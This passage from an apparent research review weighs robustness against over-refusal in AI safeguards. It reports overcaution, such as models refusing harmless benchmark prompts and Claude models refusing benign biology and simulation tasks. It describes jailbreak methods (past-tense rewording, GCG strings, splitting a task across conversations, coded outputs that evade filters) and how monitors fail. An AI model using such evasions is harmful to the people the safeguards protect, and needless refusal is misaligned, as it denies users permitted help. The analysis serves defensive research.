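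This conflict applies to every classifier. Suppose that in 9,500 of 10,000 examples the strong clue is right, and in the other 500 only the weak clues are right. When the attacker reverses the weak clues in the 9,500, those examples look exactly like the 500 but need the opposite answer. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy makes at most 100 mistakes, so it can follow the strong clue in at most 100 of the 500, or 20%. Because it can't tell the attacked examples from the 500, it follows the strong clue at the same rate and gets at most about 1,900 of the 9,500 right. In the remaining 500, the attack makes all the clues point to the wrong answer. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%.

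In general, if the strong clue is right with probability p and the classifier's standard error is at most δ, its robust accuracy is at most pδ/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier with 96% standard accuracy can reach at most 76% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the strong clue gets 95% on both measures. Raising standard accuracy from 95% to 99% lowers the limit on robust accuracy by 76 points, from 95% to 19%. More training data does not raise the limit, because the attacker has made examples of the two classes indistinguishable. Dual-use requests create their floor in the same way, except that the harmful and harmless ones are indistinguishable without anyone altering them.

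A deployed safeguard faces this conflict only if its most useful evidence is easy to fake. Tone and vocabulary may help a classifier recognise ordinary harmful requests, but an attacker can easily change both. The content of a dangerous answer is harder to change because the attacker needs the answer to be usable. Where the conflict exists, robustness necessarily lowers accuracy on ordinary traffic, so the safeguard refuses more requests needlessly or misses more harm.

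Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images aren't like the invented task. In four standard image collections, they measured the distance between images with different labels, defined as the largest difference in any single pixel value. Apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures, the closest pairs were at least three times as far apart as the change attackers usually make in experiments. In a collection of handwritten digits, the closest training images with different labels were 0.737 apart, while the usual attack changes each pixel by at most 0.1.

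They then proved that such a gap removes the conflict. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart and the attacker can move an image by less than r, the altered image stays closer to its own class than to any other. A classifier that picks the nearest class is therefore always right, with or without an attack. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, by contrast, the bell curves of the two classes overlap, and the attacker can shift each weak clue by the full distance between the class averages.

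The proof shows that a perfect classifier exists, but the classifier's rule requires the distance to every image that could ever occur. In practice, training still involved a trade-off. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, ordinary training gave 93.8% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while the most robust method gave 84.5% standard accuracy and 48.6% robust accuracy. When Yang and colleagues added dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the same method reached 84.7% and 52.3%. On a collection of house numbers, dropout raised one robust method's standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since a routine technique improved both measures, at least part of the earlier loss in accuracy came from the training method. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off in image classification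 is "not intrinsic".

Which side is right depends on how far apart the classes are compared with how far an attacker can move an example. For images, researchers can compare these distances by limiting the attacker to small changes in pixels. People who attack a chatbot have no such limit, since they can replace every word of a request and keep its purpose. Yang and colleagues warn that tidy image collections may give a false sense of security, and they say that identifying criminal activity needs a much broader kind of robustness. Their theorem also can't apply to dual-use requests, where the distance between the two classes is zero. For harmful requests that remain recognisable under any disguise that works, the theorem gives a reason to expect false positives to fall as methods improve.

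### Extra data and larger models

A shortage of training data can also create a trade-off. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, by Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), studies cases in which a perfectly accurate and robust predictor exists. They point out that people already classify images robustly, since attackers choose changes that people can't see. They found that the extra examples that robust training adds can make a predictor less accurate, even when those examples are labelled correctly.

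For example, suppose the output always equals the first of two inputs, and the second has no effect. Before seeing any data, a learner assumes that both effects are 0, which is wrong only for the first input. It then sees one correct example in which both inputs and the output are 1. If it chooses the rule with the smallest coefficients that fits this example, it gives each input an effect of 0.5. Its estimate for the first input has improved, but its estimate for the second is now wrong. If the first input has a variance of 1 in ordinary use and the second has a variance of 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

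With enough varied examples, the learner would find the true rule and the loss in accuracy would disappear. Labelled examples are expensive, so Raghunathan and colleagues examined robust self-training, which also uses unlabelled ones. A model trained in the ordinary way first labels the extra data. A new model then trains on all the data, with a penalty for changing its answer when an attacker alters an input. They proved that, for linear prediction without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, the new model is at least as accurate as the ordinary one on normal inputs and makes no additional errors under attack.

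The benefit was smaller in practice. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 95.2% standard accuracy and almost no robustness, while robust training gave 87.3% standard accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images to robust training raised its figures to 91.8% and 58.5%, which reduced the loss of standard accuracy from 7.9 points to 3.4. A fairer comparison is with an ordinary model that also used the extra images. That model reached 96.4%, so the loss was 4.6 points.

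The theorem covers only linear models, so it doesn't guarantee that a company can make a safeguard robust without losing accuracy. But it does show that a measured loss of accuracy isn't proof that the loss is unavoidable. Companies that run popular chatbots have plenty of unlabelled text, although more of it won't reveal the purpose behind a dual-use request.

Robustness may unavoidably require more training data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared how many examples a learner needs with and without an attacker. In their main model, examples of two classes form two round clouds in a space with D dimensions, where D could be the number of pixels in an image. They set the spread of the clouds so that a single example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. If the attacker can change every coordinate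 by a fixed small amount, a robust classifier needs about √D times as many examples, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor. For D = 10,000, this is about a hundred times as many. The bound holds for every learning algorithm.

But the bound depends on how the data are distributed. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed a model in which every coordinate is either +1 or −1, much as most pixels in a scanned digit are black or white. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values needs no more examples than it would without an attacker, because rounding erases small changes. Adding such a step to a neural network greatly reduced the number of digit images it needed to become robust.

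Experiments on CIFAR-10 showed signs of a shortage of training examples. A network learned to classify its training images correctly even under attack, but it classified only 47% of new images correctly under attack. For safeguards, needing more examples is one of the easier problems to handle, because the company deals with it during training and users don't face more refusals as a result. The company can also generate artificial examples, as Anthropic does for its classifiers, though these help only if they resemble what attackers write.

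Robustness may also require a larger model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured robustness by smoothness, meaning that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest change in the output per unit of change in the input, so a small L means a robust model. Suppose a model has p adjustable numbers, called parameters, and fits n noisy examples in D dimensions more closely than the noise should allow. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for how close the fit is, L is then at least about

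√(nD/p).

The proof is a counting argument. Because the labels contain noise, fitting all of them depends partly on chance. Any one function with Lipschitz constant L fits them all with probability at most about e^(−nD/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p clearly different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nD/L². Rearranging this gives the bound.

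With a million examples in 100 dimensions, a model needs about a million parameters to fit the data at all, but about 100 million to fit it smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke also constructed smooth functions of about this size, so the bound can't be much improved. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they estimated that a good robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robust networks at that time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They call this discussion "highly speculative", partly because nobody knows the effective dimension of real images.

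The law assumes isoperimetry, meaning that a smooth function takes almost the same value on nearly all inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) proves versions for several other kinds of data, including sequences in which each example depends on the one before, and for models with more than one output. It also recovers the original rate with different constants. The law therefore seems to hold quite widely, but Bubeck and Sellke note that a developer can avoid it by stopping training before the model begins to fit the noise.

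If the law applies to a safeguard classifier, part of its computing cost is unavoidable because the classifier needs a minimum number of parameters. The cost of running each parameter still depends on hardware and engineering. The law concerns small changes to an input, whereas a jailbreak may rewrite the whole request. A large, smooth classifier could still misjudge a request that looks nothing like its training data.

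### Behaviours that training makes rare

Results about language models deal more directly with jailbreaks. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether training can make a model safe if it makes bad behaviour very rare but doesn't remove it entirely. They score each sentence from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, and treat the model as a mixture:

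P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊.

P₋ is a component of the model that behaves badly, P₊ is one that behaves well, and α is the weight of P₋ before the model reads a prompt. Refusal training makes α small. A prompt changes the weights, because the model treats the text so far as evidence about what kind of text comes next. β measures how much evidence one sentence can provide, on average, to distinguish the components.

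Their main theorem is that if α is above zero, some prompt makes the model behave almost as badly as P₋. A prompt of the following number of sentences is enough:

(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)/β,

where ε is how close the behaviour must come to that of the bad component. The proof assumes that the model really is such a mixture, that the two components remain distinguishable and that the bad one stays bad whatever the prompt.

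The logarithm means that even very thorough training gives limited protection. If α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of about five sentences. Further training that makes the behaviour another billion times rarer raises this to only about nine. Prompts of these lengths are sufficient, but shorter ones might also work.

Wolf and colleagues extended the theorem to three common defences. When a company places its own instructions before the user's message, the prompt length sufficient for a successful attack grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's earlier refusals count as evidence for good behaviour, so the user needs more text in total. The company can also generate n answers and show only the best-behaved one, which adds ln(n)/β sentences to the sufficient length. With β = 5, generating 1,000 answers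 adds about 1.4 sentences, and each further sentence requires about 150 times as many answers. If the actual length of a successful prompt follows the formula, the number of answers the company must generate grows exponentially with the number of sentences added.

They tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, a fairly small model from Meta. The theory predicted that the model's behaviour would change after about three sentences, which was close to what they observed. An instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. The behaviours tested were traits such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration rather than dangerous technical help, and they had to train a separate model to stand in for the bad component. Based on their measurements, they also conjecture that refusal training may raise β while lowering α, which would make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out.

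The theorem covers a model that relies on its training, its instructions or a choice among its own answers. It doesn't cover a system with separate classifiers, or one that changes the model's internal state while it answers, an approach Wolf and colleagues recommend pursuing as a defence. Where the theorem applies, a company can avoid its result only by making α exactly zero or by keeping prompts very short. Making α zero would mean removing the underlying knowledge, and useful abilities with it. A chatbot that accepts only a few sentences can't review a contract or a computer program. A company that wants to keep these abilities has to pay for safeguards outside the model.

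### Harmless parts of a harmful task

Separate filters have limits too. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) examined filters that judge the meaning of a model's inputs or outputs. They start from Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is permitted. A filter therefore can't correctly judge all the code a model might write.

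Strictly, Rice's theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this and point to virus detection as evidence that the problem is also hard on real machines. The theorem rules out a filter that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one. A company could still make a safe filter by blocking every program it can't verify, but the filter would then refuse a lot of harmless code.

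They also consider a filter that sees only the model's answer, when the user may have a private code the filter doesn't know. Any harmless-looking answer could then be a harmful one in coded form. If the rules forbid both the plain and the coded version, the filter has to block every answer or none. This assumes the model can apply any such code accurately. The strict form of the result doesn't cover filters that read the user's request together with the answer. That is a reason to build safeguards that examine the whole exchange, although they need more computing than a check of the answer alone.

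Their result about harmful tasks that a user splits into harmless steps is harder for deployed systems to avoid. With the homework helper, a pupil could ask a general question about each step of exercise 4 in a separate conversation, then combine the replies into a finished answer that none of them contains. A filter that judges each conversation alone can't determine what the user will do with the pieces, even if it analyzes each one perfectly.

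Each of those pieces is a dual-use request that honest users also make. To stop attackers from dividing up tasks, a company that relies on filters would have to refuse the pieces to everyone. In the extreme case, it could allow only pre-approved combinations of requests and answers, but the model would then be little more than a lookup table. Filters that see one conversation at a time therefore can't prevent this attack without refusing too many honest requests or making the model less capable.

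Glukhov and colleagues also argue that this threat has limits. The user has to know which parts of a dangerous procedure to ask for and how to combine them. Someone who knows that may already have most of the answer, and gains less from the model than a novice who gets the whole procedure at once. They conclude that companies should treat misuse as a computer security problem, using access controls and user monitoring to provide the context that a single conversation lacks.

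### Filters that compute less than the model

A company usually wants its filter to use much less computing than the model, because the filter has to check all traffic. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines how saving computing in this way can weaken protection. Its main theorem uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that anyone can seal quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computing.

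"On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment" proves that, if time-lock puzzles exist (problems that can't be solved in less than a set amount of time), there are language models that no fast prompt filter can protect. For any varied source of harmless prompts, there is a source of harmful prompts that looks the same to any filter that runs much faster than the model. The model has enough computing time to work out what a prompt contains, but the filter doesn't. The theorem covers filters that can study the model's answers beforehand but have no access to its internal workings while in use.

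The theorem proves that such models exist, but it doesn't establish that ChatGPT or Claude is one of them. Ball and colleagues built their model for the proof and concede that its behaviour may be contrived. A real model would have to solve the puzzle and then comply with what it found, which its refusal training might prevent. They respond that supposedly artificial weaknesses have led to real losses before. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million on the cryptocurrency system Ethereum through a flaw that had seemed only theoretical.

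Two related theorems apply to any filter that runs in polynomial time, which includes all practical filters. They need weaker cryptographic assumptions, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by having a public key that the attacker can use. This makes them more relevant to a model that someone has sabotaged, or that deceives its developer, than to a company's ordinary chatbot. Another theorem shows that filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them can fail if watermarks (hidden marks in text) exist that survive the same kinds of rewriting.

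Checking the answer doesn't always remove the difficulty. Ball and colleagues proved that for any model there is a second model, and a standard of harm, such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful answers from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter uses more computing than the model. The theorem matters most when harm is hard to see in the text, as in their example of a complex business plan that subtly steers a company away from certain clients. Instructions for a weapon have to be understandable to the person who wants them, so an expert or a good classifier has more to recognise.

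Of these results, the one about fast filters has the clearest consequence for cost. If a company wants protection against every model and attacker that the theorem allows, its filter must either use nearly as much computing as the model or have access to the model's internal state. A filter that used as much computing as the model would remove this particular obstacle and roughly double the computing needed for each request. That is expensive, but it is a fixed multiple that doesn't rise with each gain in robustness.

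A detector that reads the model's internal state might avoid most of that computation, because the model has already done the processing needed to determine what the prompt contains. The theorem does not cover such detectors, and whether they can reliably recognise harmful content in that state has to be tested by experiment.

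## Experiments on hardening the model itself: refusals and lost ability

Experiments often find that changing a model to resist misuse makes it refuse harmless requests, lose ability, or both. The size of the loss depends heavily on the method, and few of the experiments included an attacker who adapted to the defence.

### Three ways to change a model

Refusal training teaches a model whatever distinguishes the forbidden requests in its examples from ordinary ones, which may be a word or a subject rather than the harm. If every forbidden request shown to the homework helper contains the word "exercise", the helper may also refuse to say which exercise is due on Monday. According to *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), Bianchi and colleagues found in 2023 that safety examples could make a real model reject safe prompts that look unsafe.

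Adversarial training adds disguised attacks to a model's training examples. If pupils get solutions out of the homework helper by asking for a play that contains them, its maker can train it to refuse such requests. But attackers disguise their requests as ones that honest people also make, so a helper trained on hundreds of refusals to write plays may also refuse to write one about Galileo. Developers mix ordinary conversations into the training examples to prevent this.

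A developer can also alter a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Zou and colleagues introduced the best-known method, circuit breakers, in 2024. *ASGUARD* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) describes the method as redirecting activations associated with harmful output, which interrupts the reply. In principle this works however the user disguises the question, because a harmful reply should still produce similar activations. The side effects arise because harmless questions on the same subjects can produce similar activations too.

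### How researchers measure over-refusal

Models wrongly refuse very few ordinary prompts, so to measure wrongful refusals, researchers write prompts that look dangerous but are harmless. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 of them by hand for a test called XSTest, including one that asks about Harry Potter's criminal history.

Cui and colleagues automated the process for OR-Bench. They had Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few restrictions, write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy. It then rewrote each prompt as five that were meant to be harmless but still look suspicious. A question about killing someone might become a question about making a realistic prop knife for the theatre. Three other models classified the results, and the researchers kept the roughly 80,000 prompts that a majority labelled safe. They also made a hard set of about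 1,000 prompts that several leading models had refused, and a set of 600 harmful prompts.

In a test of 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more hard harmless ones. The rank correlation between the two was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Claude models refused the most prompts of both kinds, and Mistral models accepted most prompts. Later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer harmless prompts than earlier ones, but also fewer harmful ones.

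This is good evidence that companies at the time faced a trade-off between safety and over-refusal, but it doesn't show how steep the trade-off has to be. A company that preferred caution would score high on both measures, even if a better method could have made its model as safe with less over-refusal. Cui and colleagues also found that newer models usually refused fewer harmless prompts than their predecessors. The harmful prompts were not jailbreaks, so the correlation concerns consumer-grade robustness.

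Some of the "harmless" prompts may be harmful. Cui and colleagues estimate that the voting models wrongly passed 16% of harmful prompts. If a tenth of the prompts were harmful before the vote, which they consider an overestimate, about 1,400 of the 80,000 accepted prompts (1.8%) would be harmful. Harmful prompts are probably more common in the hard set, because it consists of prompts that several models refused.

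The product rankings from both tests are now mainly of historical interest. XSTest was already too easy for Llama 3 70B, which answered nearly all of it properly, and the models in Cui and colleagues' comparison are at least two years old. Researchers still use the tests' prompts to compare defences.

### Refusals by models from 2026

Recent models can still refuse a large share of harmless requests in sensitive fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign questions 91.7% of the time, though there were only 12 of them, each asked five times. Across all the questions, including riskier ones, Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.6%, while Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro each refused less than 1%. Refusal rates also depended on how the researchers framed the prompts. One alternative framing raised Nova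 Pro's rate from 0.6% to 86.7%.

Another biology test, *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), gave a very different result. It tests models on reasoning about laboratory procedures and modifying them. Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models refused none of 1,490 requests, and Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1%. The questions differ from those in RefusalBench, so comparing the two results can't show how much Claude improved between versions 4.7 and 5.

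*GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models can simulate environments in text, found high refusal rates for four Claude models:

| Model | Items refused | Score on the items it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.2% | 36.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.9% | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 44.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4% | 44.9% |

Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 did almost equally well when they answered. If refusals count as wrong answers, their scores become about 16% and 26%, so most of the apparent difference in ability comes from refusals. Over 99% of the refusals carried a notice that the request had triggered restrictions on cyber content, which suggests that separate classifiers caused them rather than the model's refusal training.

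Newer models don't always refuse less. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) tested how models choose between a sure option and a gamble in various situations. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused, but Opus 5.5 refused so often that the researchers left it out of their analysis. In one task, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. The order of the options doesn't affect how harmful the question is, so these refusals were probably reactions to wording. A safety filter was involved here too, and it returned no explanation.

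The 2026 results therefore describe whole products, in which both training and filters affect the outcome. To find out how much a change to the model increases refusals or reduces ability, researchers need to compare the same model with and without the change.

### Circuit breakers and ASGuard

Park and colleagues made such a comparison on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their main attack puts a harmful request into the past tense. A model that refuses to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail may answer if asked how people used to make them, as if this were a history question. The researchers used another model to reword each of 100 harmful requests 20 times, then measured the attack success rate under several defences.

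The main results for Llama 3.1 8B are below. The harmless prompts come from OR-Bench's hard set, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 88.5% | 28.9% | 68.2% |
| Training with 5% past-tense refusals | 21% | 94.1% | 50.8% | 67.8% |
| Training with 30% past-tense refusals | 3% | 91.9% | 80.3% | 67.7% |
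| Circuit breakers | 0% | 85.1% | 84.8% | 68.2% |
| ASGuard | 8% | 96.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

Circuit breakers stopped every past-tense attack, but the model then refused nearly three times as many of the harmless prompts as before, and slightly fewer of the openly harmful ones. Park and colleagues combine these side effects in an "R-Score", on which circuit breakers get 30.6.

The R-Score averages three parts: the improvement on harmful prompts as a share of the possible improvement, the share of answers to harmless prompts that the model keeps, and how closely its MMLU score matches the original. An unchanged model would get 0%, 100% and 100%, for a score of 66.7. ASGuard, Park and colleagues' own method, gets 71.8, only five points more. The average also hides a rise in refusals of harmless prompts from 28.9% to 66.8%, because the improvement on harmful prompts offsets it.

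Circuit breakers had little effect on the other three models. They lowered the attack success rate from 51% to 47% on Qwen 2.5, from 38% to 36% on Gemma 2 and from 28% to 20% on OLMo 2, and refusals of harmless requests changed by less than one point. Only Llama, therefore, showed a large increase in these refusals. Park and colleagues trained the circuit breakers on only 100 past-tense attacks mixed with ordinary chat, and a broader training set might have helped the models separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

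ASGuard is meant to be more selective. Park and colleagues looked for attention heads (the parts of a model that combine information from different words) that were active only when the past-tense trick worked. They found eleven in Llama. They learned how much to strengthen or weaken the signals from these heads, trained the model to refuse with that adjustment in place, and then removed it.

As a check, they applied the same procedure to ten heads chosen at random. This lowered the attack success rate to 5%, but the model refused 89.0% of the harmless prompts. With the right heads, the attack success rate was 8% and the model refused 66.8% of the harmless prompts. Choosing the heads better therefore avoided about 22 percentage points of over-refusal at roughly similar protection, so at least that much of the over-refusal depended on the method.

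The two training mixes also give a rough test of whether refusals of harmless requests rise faster as robustness increases. On Llama, the weaker mix added about 1.0 point of these refusals for each point it took off the attack success rate, and moving from the weaker mix to the stronger one added 1.6 for each further point. On OLMo 2, the corresponding figures were 2.1 and 2.6. On Gemma 2, the weaker mix had already stopped every attack, so the stronger one added six points of refusals without reducing attack success further.

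Qwen 2.5 showed the opposite pattern. The weaker mix barely reduced attacks but added 26 points of refusals of harmless prompts, or 6.5 points for each point of protection. The stronger mix stopped all the attacks and added only 1.3 points of refusals per point of protection, although the model then refused 98.5% of the harmless prompts. Three of the four models fit the claim of rising costs, but the support is weak because each model had only two steps.

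Park and colleagues report no attack designed to get around any of these defences. The training examples and the past-tense test also came from the same 100 requests, which makes the test easier. The researchers also tried the version of ASGuard trained on past-tense attacks against two kinds that were not in its training. The success rate fell from 15% to 1% for GCG, which adds a computer-optimised string of characters to a request, and from 30% to 15% for LogiBreak, which translates the request into formal logic. Some protection therefore carries over to other attacks, but an attacker who has studied ASGuard would be a harder test.

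### TERM's gains on both measures

Dang, Zhang and colleagues claim in *TERM* (November 2026) that their method reduces both successful attacks and over-refusal. The method intervenes while the model writes and leaves its parameters unchanged. TERM compares how widely the model spreads its attention over the preceding text with how widely the model did so while reading the prompt. If the attention stays unusually diffuse, the method shrinks or reverses the change that one layer makes to the model's activations.

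Dang and colleagues tested seven families of attack and measured over-refusal on XSTest and a similar test, OKTest. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Attacks blocked | Harmless prompts refused | Change on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1% → 97.0% | 5.6% → 1.4% | −2.7 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41.4% → 98.4% | 5.0% → 0.6% | −3.8 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.3% → 89.3% | 13.7% → 6.8% | −0.1 points |

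TERM also kept 94.3% of the undefended Llama model's writing speed. If these results hold up, a model can be made more robust without refusing more harmless requests.

Versions of TERM with one part removed provide the best evidence that the method matters. Without the comparison with the prompt, TERM still blocked 93.7% of attacks on Llama but refused 77.8% of harmless prompts. Without the step that accumulates the signal over time, it blocked 94.0% and refused 83.4%. A researcher who tested only these versions could easily conclude that robustness is incompatible with usefulness.

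The improvement was less consistent on other models. On Gemma 3 4B, TERM raised the share of blocked attacks from 42.7% to 63.3%, but over-refusal rose from 8.7% to 11.7%. On Qwen3 14B, over-refusal rose from 2.9% to 7.4%. Dang and colleagues also followed individual prompts on that model. Of all the attack prompts, 15.9% had worked before TERM was applied and were blocked afterward, while 8.6% had been blocked before and then got through.

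Dang and colleagues' over-refusal tests were fairly easy. Without any defence, Llama 3.1 8B refused 5.6% of their harmless prompts, compared with 28.9% of those in OR-Bench's hard set. TERM's 1.4% and ASGuard's 66.8% therefore can't be compared directly, and TERM might do worse on the harder prompts.

Dang and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to TERM either. They used the same attack prompts against every defence and left adaptive attacks to future work. An attacker who knew about TERM could search for prompts that keep the model's attention concentrated. The experiments did not test how difficult that would be, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* that other defences that read a model's internal state had failed against such attackers.

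### From the alignment tax to the safety tax

TERM's lower mathematics scores are an example of capability loss, which researchers also call the alignment tax. Alignment means training a model to behave as people want. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of the idea, in 2021. They raised the possibility that an aligned model would be weaker than the raw model it came from.

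The concern grew with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Ouyang and colleagues used in 2022 to train models towards answers that people prefer. Lin and colleagues later made the first comprehensive study of this loss of ability, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). They found that the training could make a model worse at translating, understanding a text and answering general questions. The best remedy they tested, merging models by combining their parameters, reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it.

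This early work concerned alignment in general, which includes teaching a model to follow instructions and be polite. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues isolated the effect of safety training on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers first trained models to reason, which made the models less safe, and then gave them safety training. This restored safety but significantly reduced accuracy on three reasoning tests.

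Huang and colleagues compared two sets of safety examples. DirectRefusal teaches the model to refuse outright, while SafeChain uses examples generated by DeepSeek-R1-70B, another reasoning model. DirectRefusal made the models safer but reduced their accuracy more. Huang and colleagues suspected that examples close to a model's own way of writing would reduce accuracy less. But on DeepSeek-32B, whose writing SafeChain's examples should closely match, SafeChain also reduced harmful answers less.

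Their conclusion applies to models that learn to reason first and then receive safety training. A developer could instead train for both at once, or protect the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax* lists several such attempts, including one that freezes those parameters during safety training. Another study on its list found that safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning.

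Two definitions of the safety tax differ on whether the loss is intrinsic. The 2025 survey defines the tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which assumes the answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as a measured difference. If J(θ₀) is a model's reasoning performance before safety training and J(θ) is its performance afterwards, the change is

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀).

The tax is the size of the drop when Δ is negative, and zero otherwise. A model that falls from 80 correct answers to 77 has a tax of three points. SAVeR² aims to avoid the tax. It first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards the model on several measures that a program can check. Like the other work from 2026, it treats the loss that current training often causes as an engineering problem.

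Park and colleagues found that the loss of ability can vary widely on a single model. Training Gemma 2 with the weaker mix of past-tense refusals reduced its MMLU score from 72.2% to 43.1%, while the stronger mix reduced it only to 65.1%. Both mixes stopped every attack tested, so the 29-point loss wasn't necessary for that protection. ASGuard left the score at 72.2%, but 19% of attacks still succeeded.

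TERM changed MMLU scores by less than one point but lowered GSM8K scores by up to 3.8 points. General-knowledge tests may therefore miss damage to longer chains of reasoning, where one wrong step can spoil the answer. Park and colleagues used only MMLU to measure ability, so their finding that ASGuard causes no loss may not extend to mathematics.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Refusal training usually teaches a model either to answer in full or to refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead train the model to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules. If asked how car thieves work, for example, the model can give a broad overview of well-known methods without practical instructions.

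The training has two stages. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. It then practises, and each answer receives the reward

r = h · s,

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how safe it is, both from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes pointing the user to a safe alternative.

Suppose a user asks a dual-use chemistry question, and the reward is helpfulness (h) times safety (s). A full answer with dangerous detail might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1, and a safe general explanation with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6. Because the scores are multiplied, more helpfulness can't offset a dangerous answer, and the model gains little by refusing everything.

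To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in the kind of safety training. They also compared two products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other respects. They gave every model about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic and collected four answers to each prompt.

In the controlled comparison, safe completions made answers to dual-use prompts safer, while safety on harmless and openly malicious prompts stayed about the same. Yuan and colleagues report that in both comparisons the remaining unsafe answers were less severe and helpfulness increased substantially. The controlled versions had the same architecture and amount of safety training, so the improvement is evidence that some of the drawbacks of refusal training come from the method itself.

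Safe completions don't remove the conflict over dual-use requests, however. Yuan and colleagues describe a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance. The older o3 answered it fully when it was worded neutrally and refused when the wording sounded more suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the specific figures even when the wording was neutral, and offered safety standards and a checklist for suppliers. This helps a licensed professional more than a refusal would, but less than o3's full answer.

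The helpfulness measure largely misses that loss, because Yuan and colleagues averaged it only over answers they had graded as safe. If o3 gives a professional a complete answer that is graded unsafe, that answer is excluded from o3's average. The reported increase therefore shows that safe answers became more useful, but not that legitimate users of dual-use information are better off overall.

The evaluation also used ordinary ChatGPT prompts. An attacker could still try to persuade the model that a dangerous detail is safe, or collect several general answers and combine them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) later applied the same idea without retraining. It adjusts the model's activations so that the model still refuses what it refused before, but explains why and suggests alternatives. This makes mistaken refusals more helpful to the user, but no less likely.

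### What small models and fixed attacks can measure

Researchers outside the large companies use small open models because they need access to the parameters and activations. With these models, they can compare defences while keeping everything else the same. Such comparisons are well suited to showing that a side effect, such as extra refusals or lost ability, depends on the method. One defence that gives the same protection with less of the side effect proves this for that model and set of attacks.

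These experiments are much less useful for predicting the size of the cost in a leading commercial model. A larger model may be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones on the same subject, which would make over-refusal easier to avoid. But TERM's results on the Qwen3 family followed no clear pattern by size. The share of blocked attacks rose from 44.6% to 87.0% on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 66.7% to 68.4% on the 8-billion model, and from 80.0% to 84.6% on the 32-billion model. ASGuard's results also varied by model and were best on Llama. Park and colleagues warn that differences in how developers train their models may limit its use elsewhere.

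Fixed attacks cause a more systematic error, because they tend to make a defence look stronger than it is when a real attacker would change tactics after failing. Measurements of refusals and lost ability don't have the same error, since honest users don't adapt their questions to defeat the defence. The experiments therefore probably understate how many more refusals and how much lost ability come with each real gain in robustness.

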